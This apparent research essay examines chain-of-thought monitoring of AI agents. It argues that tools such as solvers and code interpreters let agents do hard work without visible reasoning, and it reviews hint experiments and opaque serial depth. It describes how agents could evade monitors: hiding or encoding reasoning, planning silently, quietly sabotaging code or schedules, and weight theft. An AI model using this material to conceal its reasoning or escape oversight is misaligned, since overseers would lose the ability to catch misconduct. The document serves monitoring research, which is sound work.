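# Tool Use and the Need for Visible Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought Monitoring

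## Chains of thought, monitors and tools

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of supervising AI agents. A person, or more often a second model, reads the text that the agent's language model writes for itself before it answers or acts, and looks for signs of misconduct or error. The method rests partly on the assumption that a task hard enough to be dangerous is also too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning down. Outside programs complicate this assumption, because an agent that can run code, call a solver or search the web can have some of the hard work done elsewhere and so has less reasoning to write down.

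Suppose a delivery company asks an agent for the cheapest schedule for three vans and fourteen customers. Even one van could visit fourteen customers in about 87 billion orders, ignoring load limits and opening hours. A person working by hand would fill pages with candidate routes, costs and corrections. The agent writes two sentences, passes the addresses and limits to an optimisation program (a solver) and reports the schedule it gets back. The schedule is correct, and the agent wrote little even though it had nothing to hide.

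Planning the van routes was hard, but the reasoning text is nearly empty, so the difficulty of the task did not guarantee long written reasoning in this case. How much that matters depends on whether longer reasoning would have included anything a monitor needed, and on whether the same thing happens in higher-stakes tasks.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes tokens as "integers that index into the model's vocabulary". To produce the next token, the model passes the whole sequence so far through its layers in order and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts again. Each trip through the layers is called a forward pass, and a 300-word answer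 takes roughly 400 of them.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems, has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has the same number of steps whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a difficult sum. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information from a late layer can therefore get back to an early one only through the tokens the model has written. For example, a small model that cannot multiply 38 by 47 in one pass can write that 38 times 40 is 1,520 and that 38 times 7 is 266. Both numbers are then part of its input, and the remaining addition is easy.

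Text of this kind is called a chain of thought (CoT). Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. At first, people obtained a chain of thought by prompting a chat model to "think step by step". A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write a chain of thought before its answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, matters to anyone reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. The first is that this training typically rewards the final answer and leaves the chain of thought ungraded, whereas a chat model that thinks aloud on request still has to sound helpful and harmless while it does so. As Korbak and colleagues note, the reasoning model's chain of thought can therefore contain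 things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The second is that training favours chains of thought that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text tends to contribute to that answer.

Once tools are available, that second reason can also favor shorter written reasoning. If training keeps the text that helps, there is little pressure to keep pages of hand calculation when a single request to a solver earns the same reward.

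### The agent loop

An agent is a language model together with a program that carries out the model's requests. Bolin sets out how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the pattern is a general one:

1. The program collects the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends this to the model.
2. The model generates tokens. A reasoning model usually begins with a chain of thought.
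3. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that an outside program run something and return the result.
4. If it was a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model continues from there, often with more reasoning text, and either calls another tool or finishes.

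In Bolin's example, a user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning and requests a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt. The model then continues from the longer prompt until it can report that it has added the diagram.

An invented log of the delivery task looks like this:

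| Part of the log | Produced by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Model | Fourteen stops, three vans, load limits and opening hours: this is a routing problem for the solver. I'll minimise total cost and check that every stop is covered. |
| Tool call | Model | `solve_routes(stops="stops.csv", vans=3, max_load=40, opening_hours=true, minimise="cost")` |
| Returned result | Solver | `status: optimal; cost: 412.60; van 1: 3, 7, 1, 12, 5; van 2: 9, 2, 14, 6; van 3: 10, 4, 13, 8, 11` |
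| Chain of thought | Model | All fourteen stops covered. |
| Final message | Model | The cheapest schedule costs €412.60. The routes for each van are below. |

The tool log consists of the tool call and the returned result; in a longer task it would contain every such pair. The model generates the call token by token, as it does its reasoning, and people can read both. But the call is an instruction to another program and contains only what that program needs. The result comes from outside the model. The solver may have compared many thousands of partial routes to find this one, and none of those comparisons appear in the log unless the solver prints them. Offloading means having an outside program do work that the model would otherwise do in its text or its activations (the numbers its layers compute).

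Real logs are much longer. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, which can exhaust the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once). Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated prompt with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. After that, the prompt is no longer a full history of the task, so an overseer who wants the whole tool log has to store it separately.

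### What a monitor sees and looks for

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's reasoning, actions or both to detect misconduct or error. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using a language model as the monitor as common practice. Some monitors see everything, but an action-only monitor sees tool calls and outputs without the chain of thought, so it would miss the first and fourth rows of the delivery log.

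*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already run AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect, so that the developer can block it or substitute a safer one. Others review actions afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how companies use monitors to review transcripts of the agents they use internally and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to examine.

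Access to the reasoning text also depends on who runs the monitor. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of what AI vendors let outsiders see, recorded in May 2026 that Anthropic returned reasoning traces as separate blocks of content, while OpenAI gave customers only summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens used. Codex works the same way, and the reasoning entry in Bolin's log consists of a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. A company that runs its own monitor over such an agent therefore has less to read than OpenAI does. The token count does let the customer distinguish a model that wrote little from one that wrote a lot and returned a short summary.

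Monitors also differ in what they are meant to detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. OpenAI defines monitorability more abstractly, as a monitor's ability to predict "properties of interest about an agent's behavior", and some of these properties are harmless, such as whether the agent used a particular hint. The fact a monitor is asked to detect is called the monitored property, and it greatly affects how much the monitor needs the chain of thought. The returned routes are enough to settle whether the delivery agent left out a remote customer to reduce costs. But if a sentence planted in the customer file persuaded the agent to favour one fuel supplier, the routes may look normal, and the influence may show only in the chain of thought.

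Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A more capable monitor may infer more from the same log, and the same monitor will infer less when an agent writes down little of its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors did better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought, which is why shorter chains of thought are a concern.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

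People often confuse monitorability with faithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the true causes of the answer. Researchers commonly test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B because of the hint but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the chain of thought is unfaithful because it omits a cause of the answer.

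A monitor has to establish one particular fact about what the agent is doing, and an incomplete or partly wrong account of the agent's reasoning may be enough for that. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which covers how developers could argue that a monitored system is safe, states that the chain of thought need not be completely faithful. The argument needs only a guarantee that the model cannot reason about a dangerous capability without the monitor catching it, so silent reasoning about harmless things is acceptable.

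A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still useful to a monitor. A model might add two numbers by some internal shortcut and then write out the method taught in schools, which misdescribes how it got the sum. If the model then writes in the same text that nobody will notice when stop 11 disappears from the schedule, the monitor can still flag that statement.

The delivery agent is the opposite case, and is more relevant to tools. Everything in its chain of thought is true. The model treated the task as a routing problem, used the solver, and checked that every stop was covered. It had no hidden reason for what it did, so a faithfulness test would find nothing wrong. But the chain of thought doesn't explain why van 2 starts at stop 9, because the model never worked that out. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning behind a result is in the text.

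### Text that is no longer needed and text that hides something

Most of the worry about chain-of-thought monitoring concerns models that hide their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a main way monitorability can fail, in which the model reasons in an illegible or encoded form or does not write its reasoning out at all. Encoding can be a way to hide reasoning, but a model may leave its reasoning unwritten simply because it didn't need to write it out.

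Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model may write out its reasoning. It may be unable to complete the task otherwise (necessity), or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to (propensity). They also warn that a model could deliberately obfuscate its reasoning if it learns that someone is reading it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures the two problems separately. No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it must answer or act without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how far a model can shape its reasoning text on demand, which it would need to do to hide something there. The study found that no-CoT capability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture, whereas reinforcement learning and training on model-generated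 data can increase controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that controllability was still low across frontier models. But the November study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

An agent that offloads its reasoning to a tool does not need to be able to plan silently or control its text. The delivery agent's solver plans the routes, and the agent disguises nothing in its text, so a fairly weak model with a good solver could produce the same log. A monitor that searches the text for evasive or coded language would correctly find none.

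Asking the agent afterwards is also of limited help. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, tended to improve monitorability, since the model may state something it had left unsaid. This works if the model had such a thought, but an agent that never considered why van 2 starts at stop 9 would have to work out the reason afresh or make one up.

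If honest agents routinely finish hard tasks with two sentences of reasoning, a dishonest agent that writes two sentences does not stand out. A monitor can treat a short chain of thought as suspicious only if the task would have forced an honest agent to write a long one.

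## The claim that hard tasks force models to reason in text

In July 2025, Korbak and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, AISI and elsewhere published the best-known argument that some tasks force a model to write at length. They argue that severe harm usually requires advanced abilities such as planning over many steps, and that such planning needs working memory to hold intermediate results for later steps.

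Korbak and colleagues' central claim, the externalized reasoning property, is that a Transformer has to keep intermediate results in its chain of thought once a task is difficult enough, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The need to store results in text follows from the architecture, while the text's readability depends on models tending to use words as people do, because they learn first from human writing. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could come to use its tokens with meanings nobody else can decode.

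A harmless-looking chain of thought is much stronger evidence of safety if the model has to write out its reasoning than if it does so only out of habit. For example, if a model cannot plan the theft of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without writing the plan down, a chain of thought with no such plan is good evidence that no theft is under way. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that when a task does not require thinking aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but gives no strong evidence of safety. They also consider the habit fragile, because a training penalty on long chains of thought could weaken it. They cite agents that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", but say it is unclear how much of this the models needed to write.

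Even when a task is hard enough that a model must reason in text, only some of its reasoning has to appear there, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the incriminating part may not. For example, a coding agent might need three pages of reasoning to find a difficult bug but only one forward pass to decide to leave a second bug in place. The agent would need its long chain of thought to find the first bug, but the text would show no sign of its decision about the second.

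In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak explains that a sufficiently difficult task is one the agent could not complete without a chain of thought. On that reading, difficult tasks require written reasoning by definition, and the open question is which dangerous tasks are difficult in this sense. An agent with a solver can complete the van schedule without a chain of thought, so the schedule does not qualify, though it is still hard for a person working by hand.

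### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Severe harm requires hard tasks.
2. Hard tasks require long serial computation, meaning many steps that each need the result of the one before.
3. The model must do that computation itself.
4. In a Transformer, long serial computation must pass through text.
5. That text shows what the monitor needs to know.

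If all five are true, a model cannot cause severe harm without first writing something that a monitor can catch.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated. Korbak and colleagues do not discuss handing computation to an outside program, and Korbak's talk goes directly from what a Transformer cannot do in its activations to what it must write. The omission is understandable, because the premise is trivially true of a model answering exam questions with nothing else available to do the computation, but it is false of the delivery agent.

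Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst risks, especially sabotage and a model's escape from its developer's control, probably require hard tasks because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they leave open whether severe harm requires hard tasks in general, and they expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. An agent that manages a hospital's drug orders could do grave harm by changing one dose. That takes access but very little reasoning, and no result about written reasoning would help a monitor catch it.

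Some hard tasks require long serial computation. One problem starts with 3, multiplies it by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, then repeats these steps twice more. The results are 70, 5 and 42, and the obvious way to get 42 is to compute 70 and 5 first. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models on this problem and others like it. Another of its problems asks for the remainder when 42,098 × 4,657 is divided by 4. Long multiplication would take twenty partial products, but the last two digits of each number are enough to find the answer. Dividing 98 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, dividing 57 by 4 leaves 1, and 2 × 1 is 2. So a problem that looks long can have a short solution, and a model that knows the shortcut has little to write. Other tasks are hard because they require rare knowledge, which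 a model may simply recall.

The main reason to think that long serial computation must pass through text is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Theorists have used this limit to prove results about what a Transformer can compute in one pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of how far models can plan in their activations, also concludes that models must rely on written reasoning for deep reasoning tasks.

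The premise concerns *long* computation, though, and models can now do much more without writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests had reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but a task that forced a model to write a year ago may not force the next one to. Architecture matters too. Korbak and colleagues warned that models designed to reason in activations for longer might not need to verbalise anything. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

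The evidence conflicts on whether the text shows what the monitor needs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which the text does not match the computation. In some, a biased prompt pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and the model wrote a detailed justification without mentioning the bias. In others, the model made an error in its written steps, then silently corrected it and reached the right answer. Such cases matter more when the model needs text to reach its answer, which does not mean it needs text to use the property being monitored. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found similar omissions where a small model, Qwen3-8B, could not reach a thyroid diagnosis without writing. They deleted the patient's sex from the prompt and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis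 right. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but its influence almost never appeared in the chains of thought.

AISI's tests also weaken the premise. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning on request, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do it unprompted.

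Designers of agents have spent years making it unnecessary for the model to do the computation itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, describes the older method, in which the model both breaks a problem into parts and carries out every step in natural language. When the model writes a program instead, a computer carries out the steps. The model still has to decide what to compute, but the intermediate results don't have to appear in its reasoning text.

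One comparison comes close to showing this at the level of whole tasks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tests a coordinating model without tools, with tools but no thinking, and with both. One task supplied a coloured grid in a file and required checking it for a Hamiltonian circuit, a closed route that visits every point exactly once. With tools and no thinking, the model solved it in three calls, one to read the grid and two to write and run the code. Without tools it failed, but it could not open the file at all, which weakens the evidence. The tools were also other agents built on language models, so some reasoning may have moved to a different model instead of to an ordinary program.

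Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement about agents. A narrower version could still be true in a particular deployment, namely that none of the agent's tools can do the hard part of the task. This version depends on the agent's tools as much as on Transformers, so a developer would have to check it for each deployment and again whenever someone installs a new package.

### What it means for a chain of thought to be necessary

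Researchers can test the necessity condition by having a model attempt the same task with and without a chain of thought. Let *p*₀ be its success rate when it must answer or act without writing any reasoning, and *p*₁ its success rate when it may write as much as it likes. The chain of thought is necessary if *p*₀ is close to zero and *p*₁ is high. If *p*₁ is also close to zero, the task is beyond the model even with written reasoning.

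Different groups use slightly different tests for whether a task requires a chain of thought. In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested models on clues of varying difficulty. It counts a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gives the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it has to answer at once. METR also dropped any clue that the model could not solve at least 95% of the time with a chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues also set the limit for *p*₀ at 1%. To measure *p*₀, they began the model's reply with "The final answer is:", which left it no room to reason, and recorded the probability of each possible answer.

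Dhoot and colleagues use the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is convenient for comparing models but doesn't show the two values themselves. A difference of 0.5 could mean that a model rises from 0% to 50% or from 50% to 100%, and success depends entirely on writing only in the first case. Guessing also raises *p*₀. A blind guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so *p*₀ will rarely come close to zero, however hard the task. METR avoided this by replacing multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and Bürger and colleagues chose problems with 10 to 48 possible classes.

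The need for a chain of thought varies from model to model. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, most models needed one for the multi-digit products, but the difference was between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking changed on small logic puzzles, which most models solved without a chain of thought, while the open models gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B depended heavily on one. The need also did not rise steadily with the difficulty levels the researchers assigned.

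It also varies with the tools, a variable that these definitions leave out. If a model without tools cannot do the repeated multiplication silently, *p*₀ is no better than a guess. Give it a Python interpreter, still forbid it to write any reasoning, and it can send this:

`x=3`  
`for i in range(3): x=(83*x+15)%97`  
`print(x%4)`

The interpreter returns 2. The task and the model haven't changed, but *p*₀ has risen from little better than chance to nearly 1, so the chain of thought is no longer necessary. (This counts the code as an action. A model could also write reasoning in code comments, so a careful test would have to forbid that.) Whether a chain of thought is necessary therefore depends on the task, the model and the available tools. The claim that "cyberattacks require a chain of thought" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the model or the tools.

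Tools can also take a task from impossible to easy without written reasoning ever being necessary. A model might be unable to find the cheapest van schedule even with unlimited pages of reasoning. Without a solver, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are then both low, and with one they are both high. This matters for premise 1 because a good enough tool can remove the period in which a model can do a dangerous task only by reasoning at length in plain view. That period would give overseers some warning before the model learns to do the task without visible reasoning.

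### Testing the claim with hints

The main experimental case for necessity comes from *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, published by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind in July 2025. It responds to experiments in which models used a planted hint without mentioning it. Anthropic ran some of the best-known of these experiments and found that chains of thought were on average *less* faithful when the question was harder. Even on the harder questions, though, the behaviour the researchers wanted to detect was easy, because a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no more effort to use on a graduate physics problem than on a simple sum. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that difficulty forces models to reason in text.

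Emmons and colleagues distinguish two roles for a chain of thought. It can be *rationalisation*, which justifies an answer the model has already reached internally and so need not give the real reason. It can also be *computation*, which contains steps the model needed to reach the answer. They expected hidden influences to go unmentioned mostly when the chain of thought was rationalisation, and to become visible when acting on the influence was itself hard.

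To test whether hard tasks force models to reason in text, Emmons and colleagues used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and compared three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the question. In the second, metadata around the question named a wrong answer, so the model only had to read the hint to use it. In the third, the metadata gave a rule for working out the wrong answer. For example, the rule might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to option C. Emmons and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and judged that the Gemini models they tested could not reliably work out such a hint without writing out the steps.

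The models chose the wrong option suggested by the simple hint much more often than they did without a hint, and they frequently did not mention the hint. They chose the wrong option suggested by the complex hint at close to the same rate as without a hint, and when they did use that hint, they often wrote out the calculation. A student project by Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger later reproduced the large gap for simple hints that point to a wrong answer.

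Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four versions of Gemini. For each model they kept 60 questions that it could answer correctly without help, because a model has more reason to follow a hint when it can't answer on its own. This filtering alone roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints. Their main measure is the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the baseline.

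For simple hints, this excess was positive in all eleven models, from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. The highest figure was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but almost always said so. The replication supports the original finding well beyond Gemini, though three of the open models so rarely followed simple hints without mentioning them that the harder hints made little or no difference.

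Dhoot and colleagues cannot tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it failed to work the hint out or because having to reason openly made it less willing to act on it. Inability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since nearly every model could decode nearly every hint with a chain of thought. The distinction matters to an overseer because different training or a different prompt might make a reluctant model willing.

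They then added four more kinds of hint, each at three levels of difficulty:

| Kind of hint | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arithmetic | (X + D) mod 4 | (D × V + X) mod 4 |
| Multi-digit product | (381 × 350) mod 4 | (42098 × 4657) mod 4 |
| Repeated calculation | 3 rounds of multiply, add and take the remainder | 8 rounds |
| Logic puzzle | Not A; position is odd | At most third; at least second; position is odd |
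| Indirection | Compute a position, then look it up in a list of letters | The same, with a longer formula |

Across every pairing of a model with a kind of hint, models followed hints without showing the work in at most 30% of cases, even where they had little need to write. If models showed their work only when they had to, unmentioned use of hints would have been common wherever they could decode the hints without writing. Much of the openness in these tests therefore came from propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning even when it isn't needed. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that later training entrenches this habit, and warn that optimising a model against a monitor could remove it.

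Few models follow complex hints, so there are few cases for judging how openly they do so. To get around this, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer and a prompt that strongly encouraged its use. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to riddles inside invented emails. In 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue.

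METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to tell from the reasoning and output alone whether a model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well, at 99%, on clues that the models could understand without writing anything. This is good news for monitoring, but necessity can't explain it, since the models didn't need to write out their reasoning to understand those clues. The result reflects either their propensity to do so anyway or the difficulty of faking a solution to a problem one can't solve.

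### Experiments without tools

METR, Dhoot and colleagues, and Bürger and colleagues describe set-ups in which a model receives a prompt and answers it, with or without writing a chain of thought. None of them describes an interpreter, a solver or a search engine. Dhoot and colleagues list every change they made to the method of Emmons and colleagues, and removing tools is not among them, which suggests that the original test had no tools either.

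Premise 3 was therefore true by design in these experiments, because nothing except the model could do the computation. The results are good evidence for premise 4 for the models of 2025 and 2026 working alone, and some evidence for premise 5 when the thing to detect is a calculation. They do not show that an agent with a code interpreter would have to write the same steps.

The claim may not hold for models that can use tools. Every kind of hint in the table can be worked out with a few lines of code at most. One of METR's harder clues is already code. An invented software update gives the answer as `len('Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet consectetur adipiscing elit') + 4002`. Without tools, a model has to count 54 characters, which is awkward because it reads tokens instead of letters. An agent could run the expression in Python and get 4056 without counting in its chain of thought. In this case,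 anyone who read the tool call would see the clue, but a monitor that saw only the reasoning text would not see the steps that METR's judge was looking for.

It is harder to predict whether the agent would also stop *mentioning* the clue. The models in Dhoot and colleagues' tests usually wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, and they might still do so with access to an interpreter. A monitor might then work as well as before, but only because of a tendency that developers can train away, perhaps by accident. A harmless-looking chain of thought would therefore no longer be strong evidence that the agent was doing nothing dangerous.

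## Serial computation inside and outside the model

Theorists study how much serial work a Transformer can do in one forward pass by treating the model as a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one simple operation and pass the result on. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

Depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, on separate pairs. Two more additions combine the four sums in pairs, and a last one adds the two results, so the circuit has size 7 and depth 3. By the same method, adding a thousand numbers takes a depth of only 10. Most of a Transformer's work consists of sums like these, so a forward pass can contain billions of operations and still be fairly shallow. But if each step needs the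 result of the one before, a thousand steps need a depth of about a thousand, unless there is a way to get the same result with fewer sequential steps.

### What writing a token adds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, analyzed what a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input gets longer, with and without a chain of thought. Without one, a Transformer whose activations have a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot, for example, tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the number of bits per activation grows slowly with the length of the input, the limit loosens to TC⁰,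 whose circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote.

A chain of thought removes this limit. Li and colleagues proved that with *T* written tokens, a shallow Transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. Their proof constructs a model that writes the output of one gate per token. At each step, the model's attention layers look up the two values the next gate needs, which are either in the prompt or already written. Another layer then computes the gate's output. Later passes can read that output from the text and use the model's full depth to build on it.

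A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length leaves the model in AC⁰, because a wide circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token follows from those before it. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 chains, but a thousand can form about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to check this way. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also found that a logarithmic chain adds little, whereas a chain that grows in proportion to the input gives the model more power on sequential problems. In theory, then, a model without tools that writes two sentences can do little more serial work than one that writes nothing.

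Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers from scratch on several problems. In one, the models had to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. They learned the task well only when they wrote down the order after each shuffle. In another, the models had to square a number repeatedly, keeping the remainder after division by a prime. They found this hard to learn without a chain of thought, but a single layer is enough for a model that writes each intermediate value.

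These results are about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, so a trained model may need to write more text than the theoretical minimum.

### The conjectures behind the theorem

A chain of thought provably makes a fixed-precision Transformer more powerful, because AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether an input has an odd or even number of ones, and a Transformer that writes out intermediate steps can. For models whose precision grows with the input, Li and colleagues assume that TC⁰ leaves out some problems that deeper circuits of moderate size can solve. Their result on shuffling five objects needs the stronger assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits get slowly deeper as the input grows. Almost all complexity theorists expect both assumptions to be true, but nobody has proved either.

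*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog run by two theorists, describes how a long-standing conjecture was refuted in October 2026. The exponential-time hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm. The conjectures about TC⁰ are separate and still stand, and the post points out that results derived from a false conjecture can still be true. But the refutation is a good reason to state which parts of the case for written reasoning are theorems and which depend on a conjecture.

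A bigger practical gap is that the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a developer needs to know how much serial work a particular model can do between consecutive tokens.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a step people can read. To calculate it, they treat the system's entire run as one circuit, with each output token wired back into the input. They mark the points that people can read and find the longest path that avoids them. In an ordinary Transformer, every token is a marked point, so the longest unreadable path is a single forward pass when the context is longest.

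A gate in their circuits may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a function to one number. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights, adds them in two rounds and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 4.
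- The output unit multiplies four values by weights and adds them in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the *shallowest* circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on size so that nobody can substitute a giant table of answers. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually out of reach, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models:

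| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The length of the context has little effect on the bound. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so a full context of 32,768 tokens adds only 120.

The bounds count elementary operations, and a step of reasoning may take many of them. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so each layer accounts for about 170 levels of depth, much of which is used to add up long lists of numbers.

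Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published its own version of the measure on its blog in September 2026. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) allow a gate to be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. They also give a firmer rule for what counts as readable. A model's outputs qualify if the model first learned their meanings by imitating material that people can understand, including code and structured data. The developer must also not have later added outputs without such meanings, or trained the model to use the existing ones as a code for its activations.

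For a standard Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it), *S* is the length of the context, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the bracket is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 and the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context would add 60 to the depth and doubling the width would add 240, but doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

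Sheffield and colleagues obtain a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B (1,976 by their approximation), less than half the earlier bound, largely because their gates can do more at once. Depth figures are therefore useful for comparing models only if they were all calculated under the same rules.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that, on past trends, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Designs that feed activations directly back into the model could increase depth much faster. Redwood wants developers to report depth because they can calculate it before training, when they can still change the design. To make that possible, the measure excludes the effects of ordinary training on the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth stays the same,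 so a low depth does not guarantee that a monitor can understand the text.

### Why tools leave the measure unchanged

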